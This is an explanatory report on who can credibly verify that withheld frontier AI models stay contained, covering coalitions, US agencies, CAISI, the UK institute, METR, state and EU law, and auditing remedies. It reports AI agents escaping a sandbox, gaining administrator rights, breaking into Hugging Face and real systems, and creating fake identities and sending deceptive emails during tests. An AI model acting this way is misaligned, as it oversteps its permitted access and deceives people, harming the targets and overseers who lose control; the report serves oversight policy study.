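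Independence may matter as much as skill, though. OpenAI's staff wanted their tests to finish, whereas an inspector would have had no stake in the results. In May, an inspector would have needed no special expertise to ask why agents that weren't supposed to have internet access were leaving messages online.

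## Would a coalition of companies and agencies be believed?

Most organisations able to inspect a withheld model have a stake in the result. Cloud providers host the model, government agencies want to use it, and rival developers compete with it. If several of them formed a coalition, examined the model and announced that the developer's claims were true, everyone else would still have to decide whether to believe the coalition.

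In *Who checks what AI can do?*, published in Science, Thorsten Holz argues that the most important findings about advanced AI are also the hardest to verify. The results of containment experiments and tests of unreleased models mostly stay inside the companies. Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for reporting their models' break-ins, but writes that outsiders could not discover, reproduce or verify them.

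That slightly overstates the problem with discovery, since Hugging Face caught its intruder without help. But Hugging Face could see only its own side of the attack. OpenAI had to establish that its models were responsible, and nobody outside the company could rerun the test to see how the sandbox had failed. A coalition would let perhaps a dozen organisations see such evidence instead of one company, but Holz's complaint would still hold for everyone else.

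### Who has to be convinced

Members of the public can't judge network rules or signed hashes, so they have to judge the people vouching for the sandbox. American voters seem to want more than the companies' assurances. Eastland, in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, cites a poll in which more than seven in ten voters prefer candidates who back stricter limits on AI.

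Companies outside the coalition also have a commercial worry, because selected partners get to use a powerful model months before their competitors and may help shape the rules. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers fear that the US government's review of advanced models will entrench "government-approved" closed ones. These developers would have little reason to trust a coalition of the companies that benefit.

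A foreign government may care most about how the United States itself uses the model. If American agencies help certify who has access, they are also certifying their own use.

### What makes a verifier credible

A verifier needs access to the evidence and the skill to understand it. It also needs independence from the developer, freedom to publish what it finds, and something to lose if it is wrong.

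The odds formula for a developer's own assurance can be adapted to a verifier. Let f be the chance that the verifier finds a fault if there is one, and r the chance that it reports a fault it has found. If the verifier never raises a false alarm, its all-clear multiplies the odds that the sandbox is sound by

1 / (1 − f × r)

Access and skill raise f, while independence and freedom to publish raise r. A penalty for false assurances raises both, because it gives the verifier a reason to look harder and to report what it finds.

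If a partner company would find 90% of faults but report only 20% of those it found, its all-clear would raise the odds that the sandbox has no fault by 22%. An all-clear from an outsider that would find only half of the faults, but report 90% of those it found, would raise the odds by 82%. The less capable outsider's all-clear is stronger evidence because the outsider would report 45% of all faults, compared with 18% for the partner.

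Different listeners will also assign different values to r, so no coalition has a single level of credibility. An American official who has worked with an agency for years might put its r at 0.9. An official in Beijing might put it at zero. For that official, the agency's all-clear would not change the odds, however skilled the agency is.

If a verifier wants the developer to succeed, its report that the model is sandboxed is weak evidence, but its report of a problem is strong evidence. The reverse is true if the verifier wants the developer to fail.

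### Partners, hosts and rivals

Anthropic's partners in Project Glasswing, its restricted-access programme, include some of the world's most skilled security teams. The partners also have unusually complicated interests. Amazon finances Anthropic, hosts its models and sells access to them. Google and Microsoft also host the models while building competing ones.

A cloud provider can see things an ordinary auditor can't, such as who has opened a file on its servers. But when it vouches for the custody of weights in its own data centres, it is checking itself. Other partners use the model through an API, so they can learn a lot about what the model can do but almost nothing about where the other copies are.

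Partners sometimes test a developer's claims. Amazon researched Fable 5, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, but that research concerned the public model's safeguards, not whether the restricted version was contained.

Rival developers have a better motive to find faults. When the leaders of six large technology companies signed a voluntary safety accord in September 2026, President Trump told reporters that they would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Elon Musk compared this to companies "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than grading only their own (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026, *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge*).

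The argument has some force. If 11 members know about a failure and each independently has a 20% chance of exposing it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.8¹¹, or about 91%. A developer that wanted to hide something would take a large risk by admitting them.

But the members may not act independently. A developer that exposes a rival can expect the rival to do the same to it. A serious failure at one company could also lead to regulation of all of them, or disrupt a sale of shares. If there is a 50% chance that these shared interests keep every member quiet, the 91% falls to about 46%.

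Nobody can yet point to a case where mutual policing worked. None of the five main failures that became public between April and September came to light through a rival developer, a named Glasswing partner or a government agency. Most of these organisations had no access to the systems that failed, so this doesn't prove they would have kept quiet.

Rivals may also raise false alarms. A company losing customers to a competitor would gain from a rumour that the competitor's sandbox leaks. Other members would therefore need a way to check an accusation before the coalition publishes it, but they could use the same procedure to suppress a true one.

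### How the US government became a gatekeeper

In June 2026, American officials gained some influence over who could use the strongest models. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which directed agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

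Under the order, a developer can voluntarily give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order rules out using these provisions to create mandatory licensing. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen the country's defences without burdening innovators.

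Ten days later, on 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control directive, which left it much less choice. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from Mythos 5 and Fable 5. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for everyone. It probably had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, and a developer can only enforce an access rule if it knows who its users are.

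The letter cited national security but gave no specifics, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said it had received only verbal evidence. It had reviewed a demonstration in which the technique found a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but only through a transparent, fair process set out in law and based on technical facts.

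Alex Stamos, a cybersecurity expert at Stanford University, told reporters that almost nobody in the industry saw a factual basis for the action. He had reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and found no risk beyond those that other public models pose. Officials may have known something that Stamos and Anthropic didn't, but outsiders couldn't compare the two accounts because the government hadn't shared its evidence even with Anthropic.

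On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners, about 20 at first. It had told officials which partners would take part. The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved each partner individually. US officials said early access would help them identify threats, from cyberattacks to military misuse, before wide release, TechCentral reported.

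OpenAI cooperated with reservations. It wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses and people defending computer systems. It accepted the delay as the quickest way to a broad release. Sam Altman, its chief executive, didn't object to extensive safety testing but disliked "the idea of the government picking the customers". On the same day, Anthropic said the government had let it restore Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations.

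Also on 26 June, agents in an OpenAI test that included GPT-5.6 Sol gained administrator rights over the internal service they later used to escape. Officials were deciding which 20 customers could use Sol while OpenAI was losing control of a sandbox in which Sol was running, and no choice of customers would have prevented that.

### Agencies that both use and restrict the models

The NSA has the skill to judge a sandbox and could probably demand good access. But according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Trump has directed the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to their staff. An intelligence agency that uses a withheld model for secret work can't publish a full list of its uses, so it would be a poor witness for the claim that no undeclared copy or use exists.

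Politics also complicates the government's position. The Pentagon has designated Anthropic a national security risk, Trump has ordered federal agencies to stop using its Claude models, and Anthropic has sued. A reader might suspect the government of treating Anthropic more harshly than a friendlier company.

The obvious civilian candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. In May 2026, CAISI announced that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with weakened safeguards or none, and it can test them in classified settings. CAISI has the access and skill, but its agreements concern what models can do, not how well developers contain them.

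CAISI's independence is weaker. No law gives it permanent standing, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*. Its previous director, Collin Burns, lost the job after four days. White House officials had reportedly worried about Burns's ties to Anthropic, a former employer, even though Burns had given up Anthropic shares to take the post.

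CAISI also can't count on being able to publish. In June, Senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told CAISI to stop releasing its findings. In the letter (Senator Budd's office, *CAISI Letter*, 2026), he asked the White House to let CAISI publish where possible, since open results help other researchers. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that a White House office had asked staff at the center, apparently CAISI under a new name, to report to it informally. So although CAISI may have a high f, outsiders have good reason to doubt its r.

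The UK AI Security Institute has shown more freedom to publish. In August it reported that models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its own tests, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. These included creating fake identities and sending deceptive emails. The institute had switched off some safeguards, so the report embarrassed it as well as the developers. Its willingness to publish its own failures makes it more believable when it reports no problems.

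The British institute's access is less secure because it is a foreign agency asking American companies for their most sensitive models. The June directive barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5, so the US government could presumably cut off the institute too. Because Britain is a close American ally, the French government would trust the institute's findings more than the Chinese government would.

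Non-profit evaluators such as METR are skilled and don't sell a competing model. METR has worked with Amazon as well as the four developers in its trial assessment, and gives technical support to the European Union's AI Office, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent*. METR only gets access if the companies consent. If it gave a false all-clear, it would lose its reputation, which would be a serious loss for an organisation of this kind.

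Some people distrust these groups for the opposite reason. Eastland reports that Trump administration officials have been wary of evaluators' ties to effective altruism, a movement many of whose supporters favour slowing AI down. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has called outside assessments "pseudoscience". An evaluator that wanted to slow AI down would have a motive to find fault, so someone who shares the officials' suspicion should doubt its warnings but find it especially convincing when it reports no problems.

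### What the new schemes inspect

In early August, the government finished the framework for its voluntary review but didn't publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), developers must store a model under review in a high-security environment, keep detailed logs of who uses it and limit their own employees' access. These rules cover access and custody, so they come closer to checking containment than the order does.

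However, they apply for 30 days, and officials encouraged companies to submit models as close to release as possible. The prototype behind most of the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have been reviewed, because OpenAI didn't plan to release it. It is also unclear who reads the logs, or whether anyone compares them with what happens on the servers. The Congressional Research Service adds that large developers may decline to take part, and that collecting sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

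Keeping the framework private also limits what a successful review can prove to outsiders. On 9 September, 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Center for American Progress, asked Trump to release the framework. In ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), they accepted that some parts might have to stay secret, but argued that the public needed to know the standards and structure of a process that could restrict its access to AI. They also warned that sharing the framework only with the largest companies could help those companies capture their regulators.

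A White House official had already said that the government wasn't going to broadcast information to everyone just because it was unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). US allies outside the process also have to guess, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that in November the administration declined to give the non-profit Protect Democracy Project key documents, despite a September agreement that followed a lawsuit. So even someone who trusts the agencies completely can't find out what a model has to do to pass.

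Several other schemes followed between July and November:

| Scheme | What it does | Does it inspect containment? |
|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle (July) | Collects software flaws and coordinates repairs | No |
| White House accord (September) | Commits companies to internal controls and outside auditors | It should, but it has no legal force |
| Super Intelligence Force (October) | Reviews AI risks and advises the president | No |
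| Paris Call (November) | Promises outside testing and shared warnings of serious incidents | Possibly, "where appropriate" |

Gold Eagle grew out of the June order. The White House (2026) describes it as a clearinghouse that uses advanced AI to find and fix weaknesses in critical systems. It makes the government a bigger user of these models. If the repairs go well, an attack by an escaped agent might do less damage, but Gold Eagle has no role in finding out whether an agent can escape.

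The accord comes closest to what a verifier would need. Its signers promised controls to ensure that models don't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways", according to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). An independent outside auditor is supposed to assess whether the controls work and report to a committee of the company's board. An auditor who took the promise seriously would have to test the sandbox.

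Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said about ten people would watch over it (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). But the companies pick their own auditors, and the wording quoted in these reports doesn't commit them to publishing anything. If an auditor found a leak, the board would learn of it, but the public might not.

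The Super Intelligence Force is a group of senior officials led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. It answers to Trump and the White House chief of staff, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). Clayton said the group would have 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report would be due in early 2027. It will also review how companies report breaches and hacks to the government, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces "Super Intelligence Force" to ensure America dominates in AI*. The News' *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* notes that Trump hasn't said what powers the group will have.

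The Paris Call is the only international scheme in the table. Six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, and the signers set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's article *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. Although the agreement brings companies and governments together, it doesn't commit them to inspecting one another's sandboxes.

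### What the law requires

The law could give verifiers a right to evidence that developers can withhold under voluntary schemes. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act is unusually explicit about internal models. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also describe how they protect unreleased weights.

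These developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. They have to explain how they use outside assessors, but the act doesn't require an audit.

The act gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow. Stolen weights or a loss of control count only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury. Deception by a model counts only if it subverts the developer's controls, occurs outside a test designed to provoke it, and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

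The unauthorised use of Mythos Preview would almost certainly not have qualified, since no weights were reported stolen and nobody was hurt. The break-in at Hugging Face might have qualified as deception, but OpenAI could have argued otherwise. The reports are also exempt from California's public-records law, and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, largely follows California's but cuts the reporting deadline to 72 hours. It also sets up an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Neither act requires developers to give outside auditors access.

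The European Union's AI Act applies mainly to models on the European market. Giving selected European customers access to a withheld model would probably bring it under the act, but a prototype used only in the developer's own research would probably not be covered. The act requires developers of the most powerful models it covers to evaluate them, protect the models and their physical infrastructure, and report serious incidents without undue delay.

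The EU also has the strongest power to inspect models itself. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. It can evaluate a model when the developer's documents aren't enough, appoint independent experts to do so, and demand access through an API or to source code. Companies that sign a more detailed voluntary code of practice agree to report serious cybersecurity breaches, including theft of the weights, within five days, and normally to use independent outside evaluators.

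Commission experts would meet most of the tests of a credible verifier, at least for Europeans. Their power to evaluate models is new, however, and it is much less certain that they could also search a developer's American servers for an undeclared copy.

### Making a coalition more believable

A coalition could borrow several remedies from other kinds of auditing, the most familiar of which is rotating auditors. US law requires the lead partner on a public company's audit to step aside after five years, so that friendship or habit doesn't weaken the partner's judgement. A new auditor may also question a network rule that the last one stopped noticing.

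Rotating teams has greater drawbacks when the model is withheld. Each new team needs time to learn the systems, and more people learn where the weights are. There are also few qualified teams. If the same four organisations take turns and all need the developers' goodwill to get their next assignment, each will have the same reason to be lenient.

Changing who chooses and pays the auditor addresses the problem more directly. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to hire their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that assigned auditors to some factories at random and paid them from a common pool. Other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit than auditors hired by the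 factories, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

The experiment changed several things at once, so payment alone may not explain the result. A chimney is also easier to recheck than a sandbox whose settings change every week. But the principle still applies to sandboxes. Developers could pay a levy, and a public body could assign the auditors and send a second team to repeat some of the checks.

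The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would license Independent Verification Organizations to assess the leading developers. A commentary in Fortune (2026) compares this with aviation and medicine, where the manufacturer doesn't have the final say on whether its product is safe. Representative Lori Trahan, one of the bill's sponsors, wants a civilian agency in charge, whose work people can see and question. Verifiers would also risk losing their licences, provided the agency was willing to revoke them.

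Publishing dissents would make a coalition less secretive. Suppose 11 members examine a sandbox, and five conclude that it leaks. If the coalition publishes only its majority verdict, the public hears that the sandbox is sound and doesn't learn of the serious disagreement. Letting every member publish its own opinion would also make unanimity informative, because people would know that any member could have objected.

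A dissenting member could publicly state which of the four claims it doubts, and how seriously, without revealing how to break the sandbox. It would give those details to the developer and a regulator. Even the public statement would tell attackers that a weakness exists, so the developer might get a few days to repair it before the statement is published. The delay has to be short and fixed in advance so that it can't be used to suppress the dissent. Contracts would also have to protect the dissenter from losing access to the developer's model, since a company that depends on it for its own security would otherwise have a strong reason to stay silent.

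Of the proposed remedies, mandatory incident reports are the easiest to test against events. In *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (2021), Avin, Belfield and colleagues proposed sharing information about incidents and auditing developers to check whether they deserved trust. Suppose a law had required developers to report any unauthorised use, unintended connection or missing copy within 15 days, whether or not anyone was hurt. An OpenAI team noticed agents on the internet around 26 May, so a regulator would have known by about 10 June, a month before the break-in at Hugging Face.

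That assumes the team would have recognised that what it saw was reportable, and that the regulator would have understood it better than OpenAI's leaders did. A company also can't report what nobody has noticed. Anthropic's models broke into real systems in April, but its staff found out only in July, so the time limit for reporting wouldn't have started until then.

California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, which is 1% of what Anthropic set aside in free credits for Glasswing. A company probably wouldn't announce a failure that could spoil its share sale just to avoid a fine of that size.

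Reporting an incident to a regulator also isn't enough. METR wants independent researchers to lead the investigation of the worst incidents, or at least review it in depth. According to The Decoder, these researchers could run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for earlier signs of the same behaviour. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner. Investigators with that access could reproduce a failure themselves, which Holz found no outsider could do.
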